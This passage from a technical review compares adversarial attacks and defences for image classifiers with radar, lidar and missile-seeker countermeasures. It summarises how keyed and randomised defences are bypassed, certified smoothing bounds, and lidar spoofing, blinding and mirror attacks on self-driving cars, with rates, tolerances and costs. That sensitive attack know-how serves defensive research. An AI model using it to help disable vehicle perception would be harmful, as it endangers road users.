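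Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence. For each image, it trains a tiny network to predict the colour at every pixel position, starting from parameters set by a secret 64-bit number. The classifier then receives the values from the middle of that network instead of the colours. When the researchers tried 100,000 wrong keys, the classifier's average accuracy was about 30% and the best was 57%, compared with 93% for the right key. An attack using ten substitute models trained with other keys left the classifier with 76% accuracy. The bypass attack reduced this to 35% for the L∞ budget and 61% for the L2 budget. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust, and the bypass version of it had no resistance to PGD, so the key made the weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

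An attacker without a model's weights can still attack it using its outputs. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested a keyed vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of square patches. It kept at least 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under gradient attacks made without the key. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps each change that helps the attack, reduced accuracy to 0.4%. This attack uses only the model's outputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the model transforms the image.

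| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in an easier test | Accuracy in a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling in blocks | 97% | 69% (other attacks, L2 budget) | 0% (bypass, L2 budget) |
| Secret starting point for a tiny network | 93% | 76% (substitutes with other keys) | 35% (bypass) |
| One keyed vision transformer | 98% | 94% (gradients without the key) | 0.4% (queries) |
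| Four keyed transformers, random selection | 98% | 98% (gradients without the key) | 76% (queries) |

### Replies from the keyed defences

The last row of the table shows the defence that Iijima and colleagues propose. They train four vision transformers with different keys and average the outputs of three or four of them, selected at random for each query. Without the random selection, Square Attack reduces the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%. The ensemble also limits the damage if a key leaks. Accuracy under a gradient attack was 96% when the attacker had one of the four keys, 28% with two and 0.3% with all four.

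The bypass attack broke keyed defences without leaked keys two years before Iijima and colleagues wrote that attacks succeed only if the keys leak. Other members of the group, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), had already accepted in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier design. They start from a publicly available network, retrain only its first and last layers on scrambled images, and keep those layers secret along with the key. With five keys used at random, accuracy on ImageNet was 72% on clean images and 65% under attacks built on the public network, whose own clean accuracy was 80%. An attack that averaged over the attacker's own keyed copies succeeded on 8.5% of images with one copy and 14.8% with five. The paper does not report testing the bypass attack, and hiding the first and last layers removes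 some of the weights that attack uses.

The same researchers also proposed giving every phone or car its own key, so that a perturbation built on one stolen device would not work on the rest. In MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, retraining all the weights of a public vision transformer gave 83% clean accuracy and 81% against an attacker who retrained the same public model with a guessed key. A lighter method, which retrained only 1.6% as many parameters, left accuracy under attack at 52% for small blocks and 0.7% for large ones. This is probably because models that differ so little from the same public model share most of its weaknesses, though the researchers themselves suspect that the lighter method does not fully capture the scrambling.

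Replacing a key takes much longer than in radio, because the classifier has to learn the new scrambling. Full retraining took about 15 hours per model on four high-end processors.

An attacker who lacks a key can also treat it as random. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an attacker who knows everything about a detector except a fixed string of secret bits, and who models that string as a random draw from several plausible distributions. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that works well on average over the possible secrets. Researchers had already developed this method against defences that do change at random.

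### Random transformations at each use

A simple random defence resizes each image by a random amount and pads the edges before classifying it. Xie and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and it came second in a 2017 competition on adversarial robustness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) states that the original evaluation did not consider an attacker who knew about the transformations.

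The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019, goes much further. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), it randomly chooses a set of transformations, their order and the strength of each. The transformations include compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT's accuracy under attack was 24 times that of earlier defences.

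Random transformations make a single gradient unreliable, because the attacker computes it for one transformation and the defender then uses another. The attacker therefore aims at the average. Let t be a random transformation, f the classifier and L the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises:

average loss = average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw n transformations, compute the gradient for each, and add the results. The components the gradients share add up, while their differences tend to cancel. This method, called expectation over transformation, is essentially how Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that worked from many distances and angles.

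Suppose that for one pixel the gradient averages +1 over all transformations but varies with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single gradient has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the chance of a wrong sign to 16%, and averaging 100 reduces that chance to 2.3%. The attacker is using the same method that a spread-spectrum receiver uses to recover a weak bit from strong jamming, which is to add up many noisy samples.

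The averaging succeeds because the network cannot undo the random change, as a hopping receiver with the code can. The network has to give the right answer under any transformation the defender might draw, so it learns to rely on features that survive most of them. An attacker can look for a perturbation that does the same. In 2019, Taran and colleagues made the related criticism that random defences without a key train the classifier only for average conditions.

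### The re-evaluation of BaRT

Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attack used in BaRT's original evaluation was weak. Some transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' gradients instead. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce transformations that move pixels much farther, such as cropping.

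Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. Accuracy was 88% on clean images and 52% under the original kind of attack. It fell to 36% when the attack left the transformations out of the gradient calculation, and to 25% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

They then tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They kept only transformations with usable gradients and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. The usual averaging attack reduced the tuned defence's accuracy from 89% to 71%, while their improved attack reduced it to 6%.

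Most of the improvement came from making the average gradient less noisy. The attack averages the network's raw scores before computing the loss, which is the gap between the highest score for a wrong class and the score for the correct class. It gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that transfer best between models. It also combines several running averages of past gradients, so each step benefits from transformations drawn in earlier steps. Accuracy stopped at 23% with only the running averages and at 51% with only the other changes.

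On CIFAR-10, the same type of random-transformation defence kept 30% accuracy under attack, and adding adversarial training raised this to 41%. Adversarial training alone scored 45–47%. On Imagenette, the combination reached only 9%, against 33–37% for adversarial training alone.

These experiments also cast doubt on the keyed ensemble with random selection. Iijima and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks that includes Square Attack. AutoAttack was designed for models that always give the same answer for the same image. The tuned random defence kept an accuracy of 85% under AutoAttack but 6% under the improved attack. An ensemble that picks three or four of four networks has only five possible selections, so an attacker who submits each image several times could average out much of the randomness. The ensemble's accuracy of 76% may therefore fall considerably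 under an attack designed for random selection.

### Why repeated tries favour the attacker

Randomness can also help an attacker who has no good average attack but can try again. Suppose an altered image fools a random classifier with probability 0.1 each time. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − 0.9^k

If a randomised classifier has an independent 10% chance of being fooled each time an altered image is submitted, the chance that the image fools it at least once is 65% after 10 tries, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. If a classifier without randomness is fooled by 10% of altered images, the other 90% fail however many times they are submitted. The two classifiers have the same accuracy in a test that submits each image once, but the randomised one is much less accurate against an attacker who keeps resubmitting images.

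*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) shows that randomness can directly increase vulnerability in this way, and that defences are often just as robust without it. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it. This fits the theory for two-class problems, where some fixed classifier always does at least as well as a randomised one.

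Sitawarin and colleagues note that counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works may be the more realistic test in some settings. One success is enough to get a forbidden image past a filter or to unlock a phone with someone else's face, so repetition helps the attacker. It helps the defender when the system combines many observations before acting, as a car can when it sees a sign in many video frames. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of error, a majority vote over nine frames is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. An error-correcting code helps a frequency-hopping radio in the same way.

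The defender could compute the random choice from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting an identical image would bring no benefit. But changing one pixel by one step would produce a new random choice, so a persistent attacker would lose very little.

### Randomised smoothing

The defender can average over the randomness before an attacker does. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different normally distributed noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. With enough copies, the result hardly depends on the particular noise, so the method is in effect a fixed classifier whose stability can be calculated.

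Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact limit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, A, and p_B the probability of the second most common. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below:

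R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If only p_A is known and it exceeds one half, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof of the simpler formula asks how fast p_A could fall as the attacker moves the image. Imagine every possible network that answers A for a share p_A of the noisy copies. The network most sensitive to a move in a given direction is one that answers A on one side of a flat boundary across that direction, and something else on the other side. Since the noise along any direction is normal with standard deviation σ, this boundary must lie at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. Moving the image by a distance r towards it lowers the probability of A to:

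Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other network with the same p_A does at least as well, so the guarantee can be proved without knowing what the network has learned. It holds even if the attacker knows all the weights and the noise level, as long as the defender draws the noise after the attacker has submitted the image. An attacker who knew the draws could fit a perturbation to those particular copies.

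The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The last two columns show, in steps of 1/255, how far an attacker could change every colour value at once and stay within the radius.

| Share of noisy copies with answer A | Certified radius (L2) | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.6 steps | 0.1 steps |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.9 steps | 0.4 steps |
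| 99% | 1.16 | 5.4 steps | 0.8 steps |
| 99.9% | 1.55 | 7.1 steps | 1.0 steps |

The defender has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies, so the certificate comes with a stated confidence. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take about 500 trillion copies, even if they all got the same answer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences, including randomised smoothing, as often impractical because they need so much computation.

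Researchers compare such systems by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certified radius at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Unlike the accuracies reported for keys and random transformations, these figures cannot fall when someone invents a better attack within the same radius.

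### The limits in high dimension

The last column of the table shows a serious weakness. Changing each of d values by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of ε√d. In a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so even a one-step change to every value has a norm of 1.5, which is larger than most of the certified radii. The usual L∞ budget of 8 steps has a norm of about 12.

The defender could add more noise, but certifying 8 steps on every value when 90% of the copies agree would require a σ of 9.5, nearly ten times the whole range from black to white. Other noise distributions do not solve the problem, because Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise able to give an L∞ guarantee for every possible network must have a typical size per value that grows in proportion to √d.

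Neighbouring pixels in a large picture often show the same thing, so a network can average them to remove some of the noise. A 224 × 224 picture has 49 pixels for each one in a 32 × 32 picture. If those 49 carried the same information, the network could tolerate seven times as much noise. That would only cancel the factor of seven in √d, so extra resolution can keep the L∞ guarantee from shrinking but does not make it grow.

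Certificates also don't cover changes outside the chosen norm. Iijima and colleagues point out that certified defences do not work well against perturbations produced by generative models or by altering the parameters of a scene. A change in lighting that a person would hardly notice can alter every pixel by much more than one step.

### Certified radius and jamming margin

A certified radius and a jamming margin both measure how much interference a system can withstand, whatever form the interference takes. They can be compared by expressing the radius as a J/S. Suppose the values of a 224 × 224 image have a root-mean-square size of 0.5. The image then has a length of 194. Smoothing noise with σ = 0.5 has the same length, so its J/S is 0 dB. If 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the certified radius is 0.64, or a J/S of −50 dB, compared with a margin of +9.5 dB for the 200-chip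 radio link without losses.

The 50 dB gap between the noise the classifier survives and the perturbation it can certify is nearly the same as the 52 dB advantage of an informed attacker over random noise. The small difference comes from the factor Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is 1.28 in this example. Smoothing uses the classifier's behaviour under random noise to bound the effect of the worst perturbation, so the defender bears the full disadvantage of high dimension. In spread spectrum, the jammer bears this disadvantage because the code is secret.

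The comparison is partly unfair to the classifier, because its guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything and the radio's margin does not. But even after its code has leaked, a radio link with no other noise can withstand any J/S below 0 dB, because the sender represents the two values of a bit by exactly opposite signals. This makes the signals as far apart as possible, whereas pictures of cats and dogs are not designed to be far apart.

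An engineer can compare a jamming margin with the J/S expected from a given jammer and find how close that jammer must come to break the link. For a camera, there is usually no corresponding estimate of the attack's size to compare with the certified radius. Suppose stickers cover 5% of a 224 × 224 picture and change the values there by 0.5. The norm of the change is 43, about 68 times the certified radius in the example. An attacker can exceed the radius by using a larger sticker or a stronger colour, without extra power. The certificate remains mathematically correct, but it applies only to a perturbation budget that the researcher chose.

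For a classifier of radio signals, the attacker's budget can be expressed as a jamming-to-signal power ratio (J/S). If the modulation classifier with 256 input values is smoothed with noise 10 dB below the signal, and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, the certified radius corresponds to a J/S of −27 dB. If the sender and jammer have equal power and identical antennas, and their signal power falls with the square of distance, the guarantee holds as long as the jammer is at least 22 times as far from the receiver as the sender is.

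## Radar and lidar that vary their own transmissions

A radar can use a secret code without sharing it with anyone, because the same machine transmits the pulse and receives the echo. It can therefore change its frequency, pulse shape or timing from one pulse to the next. Some lidars on self-driving cars now vary their pulses too, which gives the learned models that interpret their data some protection against false signals but none against misleading objects.

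### The wartime contest over radar

Most early radars worked on a single frequency, because changing it meant changing the electronics. In February 1942, British raiders captured parts of a Würzburg, a German radar that directed anti-aircraft guns, from a site on the French coast. Knowing the radar's frequency, the British could cut chaff into strips about 27 cm long, half the radar's wavelength, so that they reflected its signal strongly. They also built jammers that transmitted noise on that frequency. According to a post-war estimate, these measures made the Würzburg 75% less effective.

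Germany had to modify thousands of sets in the field to work on other frequencies. The British already knew where many of the radars stood, so when a familiar signal disappeared, they could look for a new one from the same place.

Scholtz reports that by the end of the war every Allied heavy bomber on the German front, except the Pathfinders that marked targets, carried at least two jammers. The Allies were using 2,000 tons of chaff a month. At one point, as many as 90% of Germany's available electronic engineers may have been working on countermeasures to jamming, without success. When the war ended, Germany was still developing Reisslaus, a radar that changed frequency from pulse to pulse, and Kugelschale, a radar that swept through a range of frequencies within each pulse. A post-war report by Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which had developed the bombers' jammers, concluded that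 the best protection was "good engineering design and the spreading of the operating frequencies".

The Swiss engineer Gustav Guanella had proposed going further in 1938, when he applied for a patent on a radar that could transmit noise continuously and find the distance to a target by comparing the echo with a delayed copy of the same noise. Unlike a radio link that uses true noise, the radar would not have to transmit that copy.

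Jammers responded to the use of many frequencies with barrage jamming, which covers a whole band at once. The carcinotron, introduced in the early 1950s, was a vacuum tube whose frequency an operator could change by varying a voltage. It made barrage jamming so effective that some engineers feared ground radars would become useless. But a barrage jammer has to divide its power among all the frequencies it covers.

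### Burn-through range

As an aircraft approaches a radar, its echo grows faster than its jamming, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and the jamming only with the square. Pt and Pj are again the powers of the radar and the jammer, Gt and Gj their antenna gains, and σ the target's radar cross-section. Let M be the J/S that the jammer needs to hide the target. Setting the formula for J/S equal to M and solving for the distance gives the burn-through range:

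R_b = √(M × Pt × Gt × σ / (4π × Pj × Gj))

Suppose a 10-kilowatt radar with an antenna gain of 10,000 faces an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 square metres. The aircraft carries a 100-watt jammer with an antenna gain of 10, and needs a jamming-to-signal ratio of 10 to stay hidden. The burn-through range is then about 890 metres, so the aircraft is hidden for almost its entire approach. Doubling the radar's power raises the range only to about 1,260 metres.

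Using many frequencies helps far more. If the jammer has to cover 200 MHz and the radar's receiver admits only 1 MHz at a time, one two-hundredth of the jamming gets in. The burn-through range grows by a factor of √200, to 12.6 km. To reach that range with power alone, the radar would need a 2-megawatt transmitter.

A jammer can also stay far away and cover other aircraft as they attack. Its signal then usually enters through the antenna's sidelobes, the directions outside the main beam in which the antenna is still slightly sensitive. If the jammer is at a fixed distance D, and the sidelobe is weaker than the main beam by a factor L, the attacking aircraft become visible at:

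R_b = (M × Pt × Gt × σ × D² × L / (4π × Pj × Gj))^(1/4)

If the same 100-watt jammer concentrates its power on one frequency from 100 km away, and L is 1,000, the radar detects the attackers at 53 km. Reducing the jamming received through the sidelobes by another factor of 100 would multiply that distance by 3.2, unless the radar's range without jamming is shorter than that.

### Radar defences and the replies to them

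Frequency agility, the ability to change frequency quickly, defeats a jammer that concentrates its power on one frequency. The jammer can respond by using a fast receiver to measure the frequency of each pulse and then sending noise on that frequency. Because it has to wait for the pulse to arrive, it can hide itself and anything behind it, but not aircraft closer to the radar.

Changing frequency at every pulse also makes chaff harder to reject. Chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind, so a radar can filter it out by measuring the Doppler shift, the small change in frequency that a moving target causes. To measure that shift accurately, the radar usually has to compare a short burst of pulses sent on one frequency, which gives the jammer time to find that frequency.

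Coded pulses help a radar resist noise jamming. A long pulse carries more energy than a short one of the same peak power, but without a code it measures distance less precisely. A 10-microsecond echo spans 1.5 km of range. If the frequency sweeps through 10 MHz during the pulse, the receiver can compress the echo to 0.1 microseconds, or 15 metres, which gives a processing gain of 100, or 20 dB. The receiver cannot compress noise, because noise does not match the sweep, so the jammer's best response is to copy the pulse.

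Varying the time between pulses works against a jammer that predicts the next pulse. If the pulses come at regular intervals, the jammer can transmit early and create a false aircraft nearer to the radar than itself. If the radar varies the intervals at random, these false echoes appear at a different distance each time, and the receiver can discard them. The jammer can avoid this by waiting for each pulse before it responds, but its false aircraft then appear only farther from the radar than the jammer.

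Sidelobe blanking stops false pulses that enter through the sidelobes. Engineers add a small antenna that is about equally sensitive in all directions. If a signal is stronger in the small antenna than in the main one, it must have come through a sidelobe, and the receiver blanks its output for that moment. Continuous noise would keep the output blanked all the time, so radars use sidelobe cancellation against it instead. The receiver adjusts the strength and phase of the small antenna's signal until it matches the jamming in the main antenna, then subtracts it. Each extra antenna can cancel roughly one jammer. An enemy can respond by using more jammers than the radar has extra antennas, or by placing a jammer in the main beam.

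Monopulse tracking protects the measurement of direction. Older tracking radars moved their beam around the target and compared the strength of successive echoes. A jammer could transmit most strongly when the echo was weakest, which reversed the comparison and steered the antenna away. A monopulse radar receives each pulse through several overlapping beams at once, so changes in strength between pulses do not affect the measurement. Noise transmitted from the target helps this radar by revealing the target's direction. Aircraft can respond by towing a decoy on a cable, or by carrying two separated transmitters whose signals nearly cancel at the radar and distort the apparent direction.

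### Copying the pulse

A digital radio-frequency memory (DRFM) is a jammer component that copies pulses accurately. It shifts an incoming pulse to a lower frequency, samples it, stores the samples, and later turns them back into a radio signal at the original frequency. The jammer can delay the copy by any amount and adjust its frequency to imitate the Doppler shift of a moving aircraft. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance.

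As with any repeater jammer, the copy contains the code, so the radar compresses the copy just as it does an echo, and the 20 dB advantage over noise disappears. Unlike a radio link, the radar cannot reject the copy for arriving late.

A jammer can use DRFM to make a radar lose a target it is tracking. To follow a target, the radar monitors a short window of time around the expected echo. The jammer first returns a strong copy with almost no delay, so the window centres on the copy. It then gradually increases the delay, which draws the window away from the aircraft's echo, and switches off. A radar can counter this by tracking the front edge of the echo, since the copy always arrives slightly later.

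If the radar uses a new code for every pulse, copies of earlier pulses are useless, and the jammer has to copy each pulse as it arrives. It can still record a slice of a long pulse and retransmit it while the rest is coming in. If the pulse sweeps steadily through a range of frequencies, this can create false targets in front of the real one, because the receiver registers a small change in frequency as a change in arrival time. An irregular code avoids this, but the receiver then compresses echoes from fast-moving targets less well. Random variation therefore cannot stop copying, but it limits where false targets can appear by forcing the jammer to wait for each pulse.

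### False points in a lidar's view

A lidar times the echoes of laser pulses, and each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. It measures in thousands of directions to build a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, and a learned detector finds cars and pedestrians in that cloud. An attacker with a laser can add false points or displace real ones. The simplest attack, from 2015, records a pulse and sends it back late, so it cannot create an object closer than the attacker's own device. Later attackers predicted when the lidar would fire, which removed that limit.

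Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, examined nine commercial lidars. On the VLP-16, an older model used in most earlier studies, they injected more than 6,000 points in chosen shapes, including a car and a person. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so the false car can look like a real one, and the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the detector. They also measured injection on six other lidars, none of which allowed this much control.

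Five of the newer lidars fire at slightly random times. A sixth, the XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It sends two pulses for each measurement and apparently accepts only echoes with the right interval between them. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the signal.

Random timing scatters the false points to the wrong distances. Sato and colleagues measured the typical error on each lidar, then simulated injecting a false car with errors of that size. The table shows how often one detector design reported the false car after training on five different driving datasets.

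| Lidar and typical error | KITTI | Waymo | Apollo | Lyft | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, no random timing | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Helios, 1.5 m | 2% | 26% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| L515, 7.5 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Pixell, 110 m | 60% | 36% | 1% | 96% | 100% |

The same sensor defence was almost completely effective for some detectors and useless for others. Detectors trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data recognise a car from as few as ten points, so a scattered false car can still trigger them. This sensitivity also helps them find real cars when most of the points are missing. The detectors that best resisted false cars were generally the easiest to make miss real ones.

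The researchers developed a blinding attack that floods the lidar with about a million pulses per second. The attacker does not need to predict the lidar's timing, because some attack pulse will arrive during every measurement and can replace the real echo, moving the real points to random distances. In an outdoor test, five cars disappeared from the detector's output for more than ten seconds. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, even with random timing, a vehicle using a Helios lidar hit a stationary car in all ten trials whenever the attack began at least 17 metres away.

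With the XT32's fingerprinting, none of the simulated vehicles crashed, because only about 100 points matched the fingerprint by chance and most of the real car remained visible. The same fingerprint reduced the success rate of injection attacks by only 3% on average, because 100 points are enough to make many detectors report a car.

### Beating the fingerprint

The fingerprint held for only about a year. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, reasoned that the lidar must accept any pair of pulses whose interval is correct to within some tolerance. If attack pulses arrive closer together than that tolerance, some pair will always match. With tolerance T_α and an interval T_A between attack pulses, the expected success rate is:

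success rate = min(1, T_α / T_A)

The XT32's tolerance appears to be about 42 nanoseconds. At a million pulses per second, the interval between pulses is 1,000 nanoseconds, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 4%, compared with 2.1% in the 2023 measurements. At 24 million pulses per second, the interval equals the tolerance, and the attack removed 96% of the points in the target area.

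An attack laser normally overheats at that rate and loses power. The researchers avoided this by firing rapidly only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. For an object within an area 20 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, the laser can stay idle 97% of the time.

The fingerprint is also very short. The XT32's two pulses are 250 to 450 nanoseconds apart, so a tolerance of 42 nanoseconds leaves only about five distinguishable intervals, or just over two bits of code. The 200-chip radio link had far more room for variation.

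A longer fingerprint would shorten the lidar's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so each of the N pulses in a measurement can have only 1/N of it. By the 2023 study's estimate, this divides the range by about √N, so moving from two pulses to eight would halve the range. Lasers at wavelengths less harmful to the eye would ease the limit.

The group also attacked a moving vehicle from up to 110 metres away, using a device whose parts cost about $2,300, excluding laboratory equipment. Against a lidar with random timing but no fingerprint, the original flooding attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h, until the vehicle was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. Against the AT128, a lidar with fingerprinting, the faster attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure may still exaggerate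 the attack's effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance without an attack.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) add a second secret in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. Their lidar chip varies both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. Both pulses weaken equally on the way to the target and back, so a genuine echo keeps the same ratio. Attack pulses with the right interval will usually have the wrong ratio. Under the original flooding attack, 73% of the points survived with the defence and none without it. However, they applied the check to recorded data from two scans at different laser strengths, and have not yet shown it working in real time. They did not test the faster attack or one that varies the strength of its own pulses. They also note that stopping an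 attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

A lidar can use a fingerprint to reject a false pulse and still not recover the echo that the pulse covered. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) points out that a jammed point cloud is close to random noise, so it leaves little from which to recover the scene. The paper proposes working from the full waveform, the record of light intensity over time that most lidars reduce to a single distance.

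Attackers can also bypass the optical path by disturbing the lidar's electronics with radio waves. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a 50-watt signal at 1.2 GHz hid objects in 83.5% of attempts, from within 4 metres of a slowly moving vehicle. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) inject changing patterns of points that make a vehicle misjudge its own position rather than the objects around it. They counter the attack by comparing the lidar's position estimate with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle.

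### Challenging the surroundings

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, use random signal changes as a general test for attacks. Their method, PyCRA, first published in 2015, makes an active sensor change its signal at secret, random times and check whether the response changes as physics requires. In the simplest challenge, the sensor stops transmitting. If it still receives a signal after the last real echoes should have died away, someone else must be sending it.

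The attacker may know PyCRA's method and have unlimited computing power, but any physical device takes time to react. During that delay, PyCRA looks for a mismatch between the sensor's random challenge and the response. The sensor can lengthen the delay by lowering its signal until it is hard to distinguish from noise, so that the attacker takes longer to notice a change. The sensor generates the challenges and checks the responses itself, so it does not need to exchange a key with anyone.

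The researchers tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed for anti-lock brakes, and on readers for radio-frequency identification tags. In a simulation of an unprotected car braking on ice, a false reading from one wheel made it skid off the road.

If a lidar briefly stopped sending pulses, it could detect a laser that floods the receiver or fires on a predicted schedule. It would not detect a device that fires only after receiving a pulse, because that device would stop too. To catch it, the lidar would have to vary the pulse itself, which would work only if the attacker could not copy the pulse quickly enough. DRFM creates the same problem for radar. Detecting an attack also doesn't reveal what the attack is hiding. Sato and colleagues suggest that a vehicle under such an attack should at least slow down, as a human driver would when unable to see clearly.

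Shoukry and colleagues state that passive sensors cannot meaningfully resist attacks on the signal they receive, because they have no way to challenge it. This applies to an ordinary camera. Even for active sensors, PyCRA assumes that the object being measured is trustworthy, because, the researchers argue, altering a radar's surroundings would be impractical and would reveal the attack. That assumption is wrong for a lidar on a public road.

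### Genuine echoes from misleading objects

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) deceived a lidar with about $60 worth of mirrors. A pulse that hits a mirror continues to another object and returns by the same route. The lidar's distance calculation treats this path as a straight line. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the object is 5 metres from the mirror, the object appears 15 metres away, behind the mirror. In tests on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, the false obstacles could trigger emergency braking. A mirror can also hide an object such as a traffic cone by directing the pulses elsewhere.

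Neither random timing nor fingerprinting can detect the false obstacle, because the light comes from the lidar's own laser, its fingerprint is correct, and the measured travel time is accurate. The attacker doesn't need to learn a code or predict a pulse, and has no reaction delay.

An attacker can also build an object that the lidar measures correctly but the learned detector misinterprets. In the usual method, described in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), the attacker searches for a three-dimensional shape that makes the detector miss a car, often when placed on the car's roof. The attacker may also require a smooth surface so that the object is practical to make. By simulating how laser beams strike the shape, the attacker can use the detector's gradient to adjust the surface. *OBJVanish* (2025), a simulation study of what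 makes pedestrians invisible to lidar detectors, reports that earlier researchers used this approach to design printable objects that evaded detection in the real world.

This is the same weakness as in the altered stop sign, and authenticating the echo does not reduce it. Varying the pulse protects the learned model from attackers who send false signals, but someone who can place an object by the road can still choose the model's input within the limits of materials and geometry.

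One defence against such objects is to check whether the scene is physically possible. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) looks for large flat surfaces with points apparently behind them. A pulse cannot pass through an opaque surface, so those points must be reflections. They should also be dimmer than normal, because the light has struck the mirror twice. On recordings of real mirror attacks, the method removed 96.3% of the false points and left 99.99% of the others untouched. In simulated driving, it prevented the false stops and the rear-end crashes they had caused.

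MirrorGuard works without a secret, and its analysis includes an attacker who knows every setting. However, it works only if the mirror is large enough to look flat and brighter than its surroundings, and if the false object stays in view over several scans. It does not cover curved or moving mirrors, or mirrors that hide objects. A mirror that sends the pulses into the sky may return no echo, so the lidar would have nothing to authenticate.

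## How heat-seeking missiles reject flares

A heat-seeking missile emits no signal, so its designers cannot vary a pulse or authenticate an echo. Its seeker, the sensor in its nose, receives infrared radiation from the scene ahead, and the crew of the target aircraft can add hot decoys to that scene. This makes the seeker the military system most similar to an image classifier. Designers have found ways to reject decoys without a secret code, mostly by measuring properties that are hard for a small burning object to imitate.

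The best-known heat-seeking missile is the American Sidewinder, which Taiwan's air force first used in combat in September 1958. Later designers all knew it well, and the Soviet Atoll was almost an exact copy. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy training text, uses a simple early seeker to explain how such missiles track a target and how flares draw them away.

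### How a spinning disc finds the target

Early seekers had a single infrared detector, which measures only how much radiation reaches it. To find the target's direction, designers placed a spinning disc, called a reticle, where the optics form an image. In the simplest version, half the disc is transparent and half is opaque. Radiation from an off-centre target gets through for half of each turn, starting at a moment that depends on the target's direction. If the disc turns 100 times a second, the signals from a target above the centre and one to the right of it start 2.5 milliseconds apart, the time of a quarter turn. Motors move the optics until the signal stops fluctuating, which happens when the target's image is at the centre of the disc. Engineers call this method spin scan.

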